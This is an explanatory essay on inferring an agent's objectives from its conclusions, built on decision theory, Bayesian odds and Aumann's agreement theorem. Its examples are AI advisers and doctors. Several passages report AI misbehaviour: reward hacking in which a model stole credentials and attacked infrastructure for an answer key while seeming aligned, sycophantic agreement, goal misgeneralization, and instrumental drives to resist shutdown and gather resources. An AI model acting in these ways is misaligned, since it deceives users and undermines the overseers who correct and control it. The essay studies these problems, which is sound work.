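# Inferring an agent's objectives from the conclusions it reaches

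## Evidence, beliefs, objectives and conclusions

Inferring an agent's objectives from its conclusions means reasoning backward from what a person, an institution or an AI system believes, predicts, recommends or condemns to what it acts to bring about. Econometricians use published forecasts to infer which errors a forecaster most wanted to avoid. Computer scientists infer objectives from recorded behaviour, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. The problem now also arises with AI advisers. They often reach the conclusions a sensible person would reach, which can lead people to assume that they want what that person wants.

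Suppose a 70-year-old man's online test suggests mild cognitive impairment, a loss of memory and thinking that falls short of dementia. His doctor, who wants him to have as many good days as possible, and an AI adviser read the same file. Both recommend that he drink less, exercise more and attend cognitive training sessions for four months. The adviser may share the doctor's aim, but she can't tell from the recommendation alone, because an adviser whose aim was to fill places on the training course or to please her would have recommended the same thing.

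### From evidence to choice

Decision theory offers a standard account of how an agent arrives at a recommendation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes the usual view that an agent's choice depends wholly on what it believes and what it desires or values. The agent uses evidence to form credences, the probabilities it gives to claims. These credences, together with a utility function that measures how good each outcome is for the agent, determine the expected utility of each option. The agent then chooses the option with the highest expected utility.

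The man's case and its numbers come from a University of Edinburgh lecture, Gutmann (2025), in *Decision making under uncertainty*. The test result raised the probability that he was impaired from 5/45, about 11%, to 2/3. The odds rose from 1:8 to 2:1, so the result must be sixteen times as probable in an impaired man as in a healthy one.

Gutmann measures outcomes in quality-adjusted life years, where one unit is a year in perfect health. A year of unmanaged impairment gives the man 14 poor days, a loss of 0.038 units. The programme removes a quarter of that harm, but its travel, lost leisure and stigma add a loss of 0.002 whether he is impaired or not. At a probability of 2/3, the expected loss is about 0.025 from doing nothing and 0.021 with the programme, so the programme is better. With the same values but the earlier probability of 11%, doing nothing was better, at about 0.004 against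 0.005, so the evidence alone changed the advice.

The general rule, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives it, is:

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o), summed over every outcome o in O

Here A is an option, such as starting the programme, O is the set of outcomes that might follow, and o is one of them. P_A(o) is the probability of o if the agent does A. These probabilities reflect the agent's world model, which is its beliefs about how things are and what follows from each action. U(o) is the utility of o, Σ denotes a sum, and EU(A) is the expected utility of A.

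Gutmann's figures are costs, so he uses a loss function instead of a utility function. Lecture slides from the University of British Columbia explain that statisticians speak of losses and economists of utilities, and that one is minus the other. Minimizing expected loss is therefore the same as maximizing expected utility.

The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. In the encyclopedia's example, a walker is deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Suppose that being dry and unencumbered is worth 10 to her, being dry with an umbrella 5, and being wet 0. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it 4. If the values are instead 8, 4 and 2, the outcomes rank the same, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it 4.4, so she should leave it at home.

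Two agents share an objective, as the term is used here, when they rank the same outcomes in the same order. Two chess players who each want to win do not share one, since the best outcome for either is the worst for the other. The two walkers share an objective in this sense and believe the same forecast, but they still ought to act differently. To learn more than the ranking, an observer has to look at choices between gambles. Someone may like Cardiff best as a holiday, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and be indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok's utility is then three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. The zero and unit of the utility scale are still arbitrary, because multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding a constant to all of them, never changes which option is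 best.

Expected utility theory is useful here because it separates beliefs from values, so one can ask which of them produced a given piece of advice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), in its section on rival theories, lists four problems for it: infinite values, goods that are hard to compare, imprecise probabilities and risk aversion. People also depart from the theory in practice.

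Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom*, describe a "dualism" between goals and actions: an agent's goals, fully specified in a given environment, determine its actions, ties aside, and an observer can infer the goals from the actions. Goals do determine actions if the agent's beliefs are also fixed. Inferring goals from actions is much harder, because agents with different beliefs and goals can act the same way. For example, a second doctor might think that the programme removes half the harm of impairment, twice Gutmann's figure, but rate the burden of attending it five times as high. She would also recommend the programme, since its expected cost would be about 0.023, against 0.025 for doing nothing. An observer who saw only the recommendation could not tell the two doctors apart.

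### Four kinds of conclusion

A conclusion is whatever a reasoner ends with, and a reasoner could draw several kinds from the man's file. An objective can affect each kind, though at different points in the reasoning.

A credence, such as "the probability that he is impaired is two in three", is the purest case. On the standard picture it belongs to the first step, before any utilities come in, so two reasoners who start from the same probabilities and see the same evidence should arrive at the same credence whatever they want. An objective can still affect which evidence a reasoner looks for. It can also affect what credence the reasoner reports, because reporting is an act with consequences. A suitable penalty can make honest reporting the best choice. Gutmann shows that if a forecaster's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability she reported for the actual outcome, she minimizes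 the penalty she expects by reporting exactly what she believes.

Ordinary feedback gives no such guarantee. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, imagine an AI weather reporter that reads measurements of temperature, rain and wind. Its developers can check its answers about these, but they have no record of sunshine. Training might produce an honest system, which reports its best guess about the sunshine, or one that gives whatever answer the evaluators would rate as true. The two can earn identical scores as long as the evaluators make no mistakes. Friedl and colleagues prove that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on the system's behaviour is certain to produce the honest system, even if all the feedback in training is correct. The theorem does not establish how often training produces an honest system anyway, which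 is an empirical question.

A verdict such as "he is impaired" or an estimate such as "growth will be 2%" is partly a choice, even though it may look like a statement of fact. The reasoner is uncertain but must give a single answer, and the best answer depends on how bad each possible error would be. For instance, someone who wants to minimize her expected squared error should give the mean of her probability distribution, while someone who wants to minimize her expected absolute error should give the median. This is why statistics courses such as Lancaster University's *Week 5 Bayesian statistics* treat an estimate as a decision with a loss function.

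When the conclusion is a plan, such as "enrol him for four months", the reasoner uses the objective explicitly in the second step, to assign a utility to each outcome.

A value judgement, such as "a few better days are worth four months of inconvenience", is about the utility function itself. Stating one does not necessarily reveal the reasoner's objective, because stating it is also an act, and a reasoner can state a value judgement that plays no part in its choices. A language model can also produce the judgements of people whose aims it does not have. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a model continuing a story in which David's ex-colleague asks him to recommend her for a job he secretly wants himself. The model has David write a lukewarm reference. To do that well, it needs some representation of David's ambition, but this does not imply that the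 model wants the job.

### How a trained system comes by an objective

Programmers choose a training objective for a modern AI system rather than writing the system's own objectives into it line by line. The training objective is a loss function or a reward function (a score for states and actions), and a learning algorithm adjusts the system's parameters to improve the score. In pre-training, as Marks and colleagues describe it, a language model learns to predict how a document continues. In post-training, developers reinforce helpful, accurate and thoughtful replies and discourage others. Marks and colleagues say that post-training mostly refines one of the many characters the model can already simulate, the Assistant, whose goals then largely shape what users see. They are unsure how complete this account is.

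A system does not necessarily end up pursuing what its training rewarded. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) explain why in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* by separating what a system is *optimized* to do from what it *optimizes* for, if anything. A bottle cap keeps water in because a designer searched for a shape that would, but the cap itself does not search for anything. A neural network may be like the cap, or it may run its own search, guided by an internal criterion. Hubinger and colleagues call this internal criterion the mesa-objective and the criterion used in training the base objective. Once training ends, the network's outputs no longer depend on the base objective, and the mesa-objective, if there is one, guides them.

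The two can differ because training checks only behaviour, and only in the situations that come up. Suppose an agent earns a reward for reaching doors in a maze, and every door in training is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" then earn the same score, and the difference appears only when the agent meets a blue door.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced the effect in CoinRun, an arcade-style game. Their agent started at the left of each level and earned 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, mostly ignoring the coin. It had kept its skill but was using it for something other than reaching the coin. In CoinRun, placing the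 coin at random in only 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

The reward was exactly right. This is why *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes goal misspecification, where developers reward the wrong thing, from goal misgeneralization, where the system learns the wrong goal from a correct reward. Shah, Varma and colleagues give a starker example of misgeneralization in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). Their agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it could follow an expert bot that knew the order. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that always visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed it and accumulated penalties, even though it could observe its own reward.

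How often this happens depends partly on the training method. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that misgeneralization is possible when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when it minimises the worst expected shortfall from the best achievable result. In grid-world experiments, existing methods based on minimising this shortfall were more robust, though they did not always find the policy the theory calls for. A smaller gap remains with any method. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that a trained system almost never satisfies its training objective exactly, because models, data and computing power are all finite.

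The objectives of large language models can go wrong differently from those of agents in small environments such as grid worlds and arcade games. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large model on 80 sets of tasks that they knew it could pass by cheating. In later simulations it stole credentials and attacked outside infrastructure to get an answer key, while its written reasoning focused on satisfying the grader. In tests without a clear grader it appeared aligned. Whereas the CoinRun agent had drifted away from its reward, this model had, if anything, pursued the reward too closely, at the expense of what the tasks were for. Knowing the training loss is therefore not enough to predict even the direction in which a system's objective will depart from its developers' intentions.

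Whether such a system has an objective depends on how strictly the term is defined. Hubinger and colleagues reserve "optimizer" for systems that carry out an internal search. Shah and colleagues ask only that the behaviour amount to performing some task well, without requiring an inner "desire", and they accept that several goals may fit the same behaviour. Korinek and Balwit call something an agent whenever it is useful to describe it as pursuing goals. An observer who sees only conclusions has to start from one of the looser definitions. But if these are taken literally enough, as Hubinger and colleagues point out, even a bottle cap has the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. An objective is worth ascribing only if it helps to predict what the system will do in new cases.

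### Three questions

The doctor whose adviser agrees with her would like to know whether the agreement should make her more confident that the adviser shares her objectives, and by how much. If the adviser had read the same file and recommended something else, the doctor might also wonder how a difference in objectives could have produced the disagreement when neither of them knew anything the other did not. Some of the clearest evidence about artificial reasoners comes from chess and Go programs, whose games have fixed rules and an agreed definition of winning. A patient's file has neither, so it is an open question how much of that evidence applies to her case.

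## The argument from agreement to shared objectives

Someone who trusts an adviser because it agrees with her is relying, usually without spelling it out, on an argument like this:

1. The AI reaches the conclusions we reach.
2. What a reasoner concludes depends on its objective.
3. So a reasoner with a different objective would have concluded something else.
4. So the AI shares our objective.

If every reasoner with a different objective would have concluded something else, the AI would have to share our objective. The argument therefore depends on whether that condition holds and on exactly what the observer has seen.

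She has seen only what the system reports on the questions she happened to ask, and those reports may differ from the conclusions its reasoning supports. Agreement on a hundred routine cases also does not show what the system would recommend in an unusual one.

Plans depend on an agent's objectives, and so do verdicts given under uncertainty, but on the standard picture credences do not. Even for plans, the dependence is too loose for the argument, because different objectives can lead to the same plan. In the case of the 70-year-old man, with Gutmann's other figures and a 2/3 probability of impairment, the programme is the better option for anyone who puts its burden below about 0.006 units, three times Gutmann's own figure. Doctors who weigh a patient's time very differently can therefore all recommend it.

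The argument supports only a weaker claim, that a reasoner with a different objective would *probably* have concluded something else. How likely this is depends on the question.

### What one agreement is worth

Bayes' rule, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives the value of an agreement:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(agree | shared) / P(agree | different)

The prior odds are the doctor's estimate, before the adviser answered, of the odds that it shares her objective. P(agree | shared) is the probability that the adviser agrees with her if it shares her objective, and P(agree | different) is the probability that it agrees if it does not. The fraction is a likelihood ratio, like the ratio of 16 that raised the man's odds of impairment from 1:8 to 2:1.

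Suppose the doctor starts with a 20% credence that the adviser shares her aim, or odds of 1:4. She asks it for 17 × 24, and it answers 408. A competent adviser would give that answer about 99% of the time whatever its aim, so the likelihood ratio is 0.99/0.99, or 1, and the odds stay at 1:4.

Now suppose she asks about a patient whose probability of impairment is only 11%, so that doing nothing is slightly better than the programme, and she would choose to do nothing. An adviser with her aim would say the same perhaps 90% of the time, allowing for mistakes, while one whose aim was to fill places on the course might say it 10% of the time. The ratio is 9, so if the adviser agrees with her, the odds rise to 9:4 and her credence rises to 69%. This one question raises her credence more than any number of arithmetic questions could, because the two aims favour different answers to it.

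That calculation assumed only one alternative objective, but "different" covers many. P(agree | different) is the average probability of agreement across them, weighted by how likely each objective is. Suppose the doctor divides her remaining 80% equally between an adviser that wants to fill the course and one that wants to please her and knows what she thinks. The second adviser also agrees 90% of the time. The average is now 0.5, the ratio falls from 9 to 1.8, and her credence in a shared aim rises only from 20% to 31%.

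| Adviser's aim | Before | Chance of agreeing each time | After 1 agreement | After 100 agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor's own aim | 20% | 90% | 31% | 33% |
| Filling the course | 40% | 10% | 7% | almost 0% |
| Pleasing the doctor | 40% | 90% | 62% | 67% |

### Why a hundred agreements are not a hundred pieces of evidence

Multiplying the odds of a shared aim by 1.8 for each agreement is wrong once the first few agreements have all but eliminated the course-filler. The pleaser is then the only serious alternative, and further agreements cannot change the odds because it agrees exactly as often as an adviser with the doctor's own aim. After a hundred agreements, the correct odds in favour of a shared aim are one to two, whereas multiplying by 1.8 every time would give more than 10²⁴ to one.

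If the adviser is trying to please the doctor, all hundred agreements have a common cause, her own opinion. Other common causes have the same effect. If she and the adviser both learned from a textbook that sets the threshold for treatment too low, they may agree about a hundred patients, and she would mostly learn that they had read the same book.

Batista and Griffiths (2026) studied a closely related mistake in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. A user tells a chatbot her hypothesis, and the chatbot gives her examples drawn from that hypothesis. If she treats them as independent evidence, she becomes steadily more confident, although the examples carry no new information about the truth. They tested this on 557 people, who had to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even. If someone guessed "increases by two", a chatbot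 might offer 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the rule. Of the participants shown random sequences of even numbers, 29.5% found the rule, compared with 5.9% of those who talked to an unmodified GPT-5.1. The participants were judging number sequences, not an adviser's motives, but a doctor who counts her own opinion repeated back to her as confirmation makes the same error.

### Four ways to agree without sharing an objective

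Agents with different objectives can reach the same conclusion because the facts fix the answer. This is clearest in arithmetic, but it applies to any question on which competent reasoners with the same evidence should agree. A LessWrong question, *Why doesn't the presence of log-loss for probabilistic models (e.g. sequence prediction)...*, tries to derive a shared objective even from this kind of agreement. It argues that most successful models learn by minimising a penalty for wrong predictions, and that this penalty with its sign reversed is a utility function, so any capable model must value truth, as people do. But a trained system need not pursue the objective it was trained on, as the CoinRun agent showed. Accurate beliefs are also useful for almost any purpose, so agents with opposed objectives can both want them, as generals on opposite sides both want a good map.

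**Different goals can require the same means.** The generals are a small example of instrumental convergence, the tendency for the same intermediate steps to serve different final goals. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. A talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), gives the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so it has a reason to resist. It also has a reason to acquire more computing power and money, because both would help it play better.

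*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues in general terms that some things raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. It lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. An AI that agreed with a government about the need for more power stations might want the electricity for something the government would hate. On a smaller scale, the adviser whose goal is to fill courses needs the man to be well enough to attend, so it will agree with his doctor that he should take his blood pressure tablets and avoid falls.

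Researchers disagree about how far convergence goes. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that Bostrom's formulation conflates the claim that something would help with many goals with the claim that many agents would pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with no risk of being caught, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law matter as well. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, offers a partial defence. Tarsney models an agent moving through a decision tree and assumes complete ignorance about its final goals, so any assignment of utilities to outcomes is as likely as any reshuffling of those utilities among the outcomes. Power is a convergent goal in this model. But in many situations no suitable notion of power ranks all the agent's options, so an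 observer who knows nothing else about its goals can't predict its choice. The observer can predict better when the agent has a good chance of near-absolute power.

There is also some evidence from training. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, gave the same 76 tasks to successive versions of one language model, OLMo-3-7B-Think. The tasks invite reasoning about goals such as evading shutdown and hiding unwanted behaviour. Such reasoning appeared in 25% of responses after the first stage of fine-tuning and 38% after the second, which trained the model on preferences between answers. During the next stage, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the share rose to 46% early on and fell to 12% by the end. Two automated judges agreed on only 69% of the labels on average, so these percentages are uncertain, and a model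 that writes such reasoning does not necessarily have the goal. Still, the fall is evidence against the idea that more reinforcement learning of this kind always brings more convergent behaviour.

The sceptics' arguments help the doctor slightly. The less often different goals lead to the same means, the lower P(agree | different) is, and the more she can learn about an adviser's ends from agreeing with it about means.

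**The reasoner imitates people.** A language model can reproduce people's conclusions without having their reasons for them. Bensinger (2023), in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, compares this to weather modelling: a system can model humans without being human, just as it can model clouds without being a cloud. Imitation is most likely to produce agreement on questions that people have often answered in writing, which are also the questions users are most likely to ask. An AI that repeats a common human mistake has probably picked it up from human text, so the mistake is evidence about where the AI's conclusions come from, and only indirectly about its objectives.

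**The reasoner says what its audience wants.** *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) measured this in 106 language models, using 20 personal decisions such as what to call a cat. Saying "I've settled on Luna" before asking whether Luna was the better choice raised the rate of agreement by 24 percentage points on average, and raised it in 105 of the 106 models. Parikh ran every question in favour of each option in turn, so a model's own preference for one option can't explain the result. But when the user wrote "Luna is the better choice, right?", 35 models agreed significantly less than they did with a neutral question, so these models do not simply endorse whatever the user seems to want.

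Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) found, in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, that a few early attention heads carry the user's stated opinion to where it biases the answer. Attention heads are components that move information between positions in the text. Disabling these early heads substantially reduced undue agreement and left factual accuracy largely intact, so the user's opinion can produce agreement by a route partly separate from the model's knowledge of the answer.

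Agreeing with a user is often correct. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) counted only inappropriate agreement, where a model endorsed something that called for correction or qualification. Across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised the rate of such agreement by about 7 points. They also examined whether models learn this from human ratings. In three datasets, people preferred the more agreeable of two replies, but by only 11, 9 and 1.5 points, and often in cases where agreeing was appropriate.

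The doctor can reduce this problem by asking before she gives her own view. Suppose the pleaser then has to guess and matches her half the time. Each agreement now favours a shared aim over pleasing by 0.9 to 0.5. If the three aims in the table were the only candidates, ten agreements on well-varied cases like that of the low-risk patient would raise her credence in a shared aim from 20% to over 99%. But another candidate is an imitator that has learned how doctors usually answer. It would match her just as well without hearing her opinion, so she would also need cases that doctors have seldom written about.

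### The best case for the inference

The agreement discussed so far is on particular answers. Agreement that extended to the methods and principles behind those answers might bring a shared objective with it. Roman Leventov's *Goal alignment without alignment on epistemology, ethics, and science is futile* (2023) makes that case. Leventov starts from Active Inference, a theory on which an agent follows whichever plan minimises "free energy", roughly the mismatch between the world and what the agent expects. On this view, goals are only tentative predictions along the way, which the agent can drop at any step. The agent's generative model is what matters, meaning its whole account of how the world works and what will follow from its actions.

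Leventov divides this model into methodology (including epistemology, rationality and ethical deliberation), science (the laws by which the world changes) and fact (the world's current state). Methodology matters most, because reasoners who share it can in principle come to agree about science, and then about facts. Leventov argues that if people and AIs agreed on all three, they should arrive at the same predictions and plans, and goal alignment would "take care of itself".

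This is much better than inferring shared objectives from a few shared recommendations, because it requires agreement on how to reason about what is worth doing. But the claim is hard to assess because it includes ethics. If agreeing on ethics means agreeing about which outcomes are better, a shared objective is already one of the premises. If it means only reasoning about ethics in the same way, two reasoners could start from different values and reach different plans, unless moral reasoning converges from any starting point.

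A commenter raised the simpler objection that two copies of an agent would have to compete in an environment with enough resources for only one, even though their methods, science and ethics were identical. Leventov accepted this as a valid caveat and said the post should have taken more account of game theory.

The copies have the same *kind* of goal but do not share a goal. Suppose each aims to "maximise the resources I control". "I" refers to a different agent in each case, so each copy prefers the outcome in which it gets the resources to the one in which its twin does. If asked what to do, both would answer "take the resources before the other one does". Their conclusions would match word for word even though their objectives are directly opposed.

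If the goal were instead that as many paperclips as possible exist, no matter who made them, both copies would rank outcomes the same way, and either might reasonably step aside for the other. Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) points out that whether copies gain by working together depends on exactly how their goals are formulated. Even with this shared goal, each copy would usually want to preserve itself, since it can be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of its twin's, so mistrust could still lead to conflict.

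### Cannell and dxu on human-like world models

The comments on Bensinger's post contain a longer dispute over whether a mind that models the world as people do would also want what people want. Jacob Cannell, who had argued since 2015 that brains and deep learning systems work in essentially the same way, wrote that language models and human brains learn from much the same data, with similar training objectives, and so acquire similar internal models. (Whether their internal representations really do converge is a separate, empirical question.)

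A user called dxu objected that the same argument would lead us to conclude, unjustifiably, that a Solomonoff inductor thinks like a person. A Solomonoff inductor is an idealised predictor with unlimited computing power that weighs every computable explanation of its data and favours the simpler ones. It could learn from the same data, with the same aim of predicting what comes next, and its reasoning would be perfectly Bayesian. Cannell answered that such a predictor would in effect recreate human minds, because it would have to simulate the people who had produced its data. dxu considered this irrelevant, because a model can contain humans without their being the part that generates its plans.

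Cannell then qualified the argument, noting that similar internal models are not enough for alignment, since people think alike and are still often at odds. The clearest example was AIXI, a theoretical agent that adds a reward function to a Solomonoff inductor's perfect prediction. All possible AIXI agents share exactly the same world model, Cannell wrote, but with different reward functions they would make different plans and might well end up killing each other. Two AIXI advisers, one rewarded for the man's good days and the other for full courses, could agree on the probability of everything that might happen to him and still disagree about what he should do.

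Cannell conceded this but kept a more modest claim. Human writing contains plans and value judgements as well as facts, so a model that learns from it may take on human values to some degree, and developers can influence the result by choosing its data. In the odds formula, this justifies higher prior odds that a language model shares some human objective. It does not make the model's later agreements more informative and, if anything, makes some of them less so, because a model that had absorbed only the written conclusions would agree too.

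### What disagreement shows

Disagreement can be stronger evidence than agreement. In the table's example, an adviser who shares the doctor's aim disagrees with her 10% of the time, while advisers with other aims disagree 50% of the time on average. One disagreement would cut her credence in a shared aim from 20% to about 5%. This result depends heavily on the 10% figure, which is right only if the adviser matches her in information, skill and prior beliefs.

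The adviser may lack information. She may have noticed that the low-risk patient struggled to follow their conversation, a detail missing from the file. If an adviser with her aim and only the file would disagree with her half the time, the ratio is 0.5/0.5, and the disagreement is no evidence about its aim. Lack of skill has a similar effect. An adviser that calculates 17 × 24 as 398 has most likely made a multiplication error.

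Differences in prior belief are harder to notice. The man's test result multiplies the odds of impairment by sixteen, but the starting odds are a matter of judgement. An adviser that thought impairment much rarer in men like him, and started from 1:80 instead of 1:8, would end at 1:5, a probability of 17%. With Gutmann's losses, the programme is worthwhile only above about 21%, so this adviser would recommend against it despite having the same test result and objective. Leventov argues more broadly that where method and science differ, even an agreed goal such as making people happy will lead to different plans.

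The doctor can check some of this by showing the adviser her notes, asking for its probabilities as well as its recommendation, and going through its working. If all of that matches and they still disagree, the most likely explanation is that they value different things. Bostrom gives the example of handloom weavers, who opposed the mechanised looms that made textile production more efficient. The weavers expected the looms to make their skills worthless and may have had good reason to object, though enthusiasts for a new technology tend to put such resistance down to ignorance or irrationality. A mill owner and a weaver could have agreed on every figure for cost and output and still disagreed about whether to install the looms.

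## How the same information leads to different conclusions

If the mill owner and the weaver start with the same priors, see the same evidence and reason correctly, they should have the same credences about what the looms will do, even though the owner hopes for cheap cloth and the weaver fears it. They can still disagree about what to do about them.

### Where objectives make no difference

The game theorist Robert Aumann extended this to people who have seen different evidence. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), he proved that if two people have the same priors, and their credences in some event are common knowledge between them, those credences are equal. Something is common knowledge when both people know it, both know that they both know it, and so on without end.

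For example, Ann and Ben start out treating every possible bias of a coin as equally likely. Each privately sees one toss. Ann sees heads, so her credence that the next toss will land heads rises to 2/3, while Ben sees tails and his falls to 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

The process takes longer if neither knows how many tosses the other saw. Ann's 2/3 could come from one head in one toss or three heads in four, so Ben can't tell how much weight to give it. They may still differ after the first exchange, but the theorem implies that they will eventually give the same number if they keep revising and announcing their credences.

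The proof treats each person's evidence as dividing the possible states of the world into groups and showing which group contains the true state. Ann's groups differ from Ben's. Let S be the smallest set of states that contains the true state and is both a union of Ann's groups and a union of Ben's groups. Whatever is common knowledge between them holds throughout S. So if it is common knowledge that Ann's credence in the event is q₁ and Ben's is q₂, Ann's credence is q₁ in each of her groups within S. The event's probability given S is an average over those groups, so it is also q₁. The same reasoning with Ben's groups shows that it is q₂. Since Ann and Ben share a prior, the event has only one probability given S, so q₁ must equal q₂.

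The proof uses only sets of states and probabilities, not utilities, so the theorem applies to enemies as well as friends. But the theorem requires the two people's credences to be common knowledge, and their objectives can affect whether that happens. Aumann notes that credences become common knowledge if the two people tell each other what they are *and trust each other*. If Ben would profit from Ann betting on heads, she has a reason to doubt the credence he reports.

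Common knowledge requires more than each person knowing the other's credence. Suppose there are four equally likely states, numbered 1 to 4, and an event occurs in states 1 and 4. Ann can tell only whether the state is one of the first two or one of the last two. Ben can tell only whether it is 4. If the true state is 1, Ann's credence in the event is 1/2 and Ben's is 1/3, and each knows the other's credence. These credences are still not common knowledge, because Ben thinks the state might be 3, and in that state Ann wouldn't know whether his credence was 1/3 or 1. If Ben announced his 1/3, Ann would stay at 1/2, but in state 3 she would have learned that the state wasn't 4 and dropped to 0. So when she repeated her 1/2, Ben could rule out state 3 and move to 1/2 himself.

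In *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, Lederman (2014) identifies four further assumptions that the proof relies on but the usual statement of the theorem leaves out. It must be common knowledge between the two people which prior they share, that both update on it by Bayesian conditioning, that anyone who knows something knows that she knows it, and that they update only on truths. Lederman constructs cases in which one of these things is true of both people but is not common knowledge between them, and shows that they can then keep disagreeing openly. A doctor seldom knows how her AI adviser revises its credences, so the two seldom have common knowledge of it. If their probabilities still differ after a long discussion, that needn't mean that either is irrational or that they have different aims.

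The shared prior is the most disputed assumption. Aumann cites the game theorist John Harsanyi, who held that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Aumann acknowledges that people who respect each other's opinions still disagree. This might count against Harsanyi's view, but they may also disagree because they suspect each other of systematic errors. The psychologist Amos Tversky suggested to Aumann that people may disregard information they find unpleasant, in which case their wishes affect their credences.

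If the doctor's adviser were an ideal reasoner, it would not have this weakness, and its honestly reported credence would give her no evidence about its aims. The likelihood ratio would be 1, as it was for 17 × 24. To learn about its aims, she would have to see how it uses that credence.

### Verdicts

Consider a doctor who has looked at a chest X-ray and must say either "pneumonia" or "clear". If she says "pneumonia" and is wrong, the patient takes antibiotics for nothing. If she says "clear" and is wrong, the patient may die. Let p be her credence that the patient has pneumonia, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss, and let correct verdicts cost nothing. Saying "pneumonia" then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and saying "clear" has an expected cost of p × M. "Pneumonia" is the better verdict when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which is the same as saying that p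 is above the threshold

c = F / (F + M)

c depends only on the ratio of the two losses, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. The formula also explains the 21% threshold for the 70-year-old man. Enrolling him when he is healthy causes a loss of 0.002 units. Failing to enrol him when he is impaired causes a loss of 0.0075 units, which is the quarter of the harm that the programme would have removed minus the burden of attending. The threshold is therefore 0.002/(0.002 + 0.0075), or 21%.

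Suppose two doctors read every X-ray equally well and always have the same credence. One thinks a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, so her threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. The other thinks the two errors are equally bad, so his threshold is 0.5.

| Probability of pneumonia | Verdict with threshold 0.1 | Verdict with threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Clear | Clear |
| 0.2 | Pneumonia | Clear |
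| 0.7 | Pneumonia | Pneumonia |

The two doctors disagree only about the patient with a 0.2 probability of pneumonia. If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 unit, the first doctor expects to lose 1.8 units by saying "clear" and 0.8 by saying "pneumonia", and so says "pneumonia" despite putting the odds at four to one against it. The second expects to lose 0.2 by saying "clear" and 0.8 by saying "pneumonia", and so says "clear". Someone who heard only the two verdicts might reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that one of the doctors had misread the X-ray.

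Doctors, like the two walkers with the umbrella, can disagree even if they rank the outcomes in the same order. A third doctor who thought a miss was 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm would have a threshold of 0.4, so she would disagree with the first doctor about the patient at 0.2 even though they share an objective.

How often the first two doctors disagree depends on how many of their patients have probabilities between 0.1 and 0.5. If 20 patients in a thousand do, the doctors agree 98% of the time. Better evidence tends to move probabilities toward 0 or 1, which leaves fewer patients in that range, and with perfect evidence the doctors would never disagree. As an expert's information improves, her verdicts depend less on how she weighs errors, so an observer can infer those weights only from her verdicts in uncertain cases.

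### Estimates

The same information can also lead to different conclusions when the answer is a number. Suppose three hospital planners must each give a single estimate of how long a patient will stay. They agree that the length of stay has an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 days, so the chance that it exceeds t days is e^(−t/10). Most stays are fairly short and a few are very long.

The first wants to minimize her expected squared error. If she writes a, the error equals the variance of the length of stay plus (a − 10)². She can't change the variance, so she writes the mean, 10.

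The second wants to minimize his expected absolute error. If he raises his estimate slightly, the error grows when the stay turns out shorter than the estimate and shrinks by the same amount when it turns out longer. Raising the estimate therefore helps until a shorter stay is as likely as a longer one, which is at the median. Setting e^(−t/10) to 1/2 gives 10 × ln 2, or 6.9 days.

The third runs a crowded ward, where underestimating a stay by a day does nine times as much harm as overestimating it by a day. Raising her estimate helps as long as nine times the chance of a longer stay exceeds the chance of a shorter one. She stops where the stay has a 90% chance of being shorter, which is the 0.9 quantile. Here it is 10 × ln 10, or about 23 days. In general, if each day of underestimation does harm u and each day of overestimation does harm v, the best estimate is the u/(u + v) quantile.

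This is closely related to the threshold for verdicts. We can think of the third planner as deciding, for each number of days in turn, whether to prepare for a longer stay. She prepares for one if its probability is above 0.1, which is the first doctor's threshold.

All three planners would give a 12% chance of a stay longer than three weeks, but a colleague who heard their estimates of 7, 10 and 23 days would probably think they disagreed about the patient.

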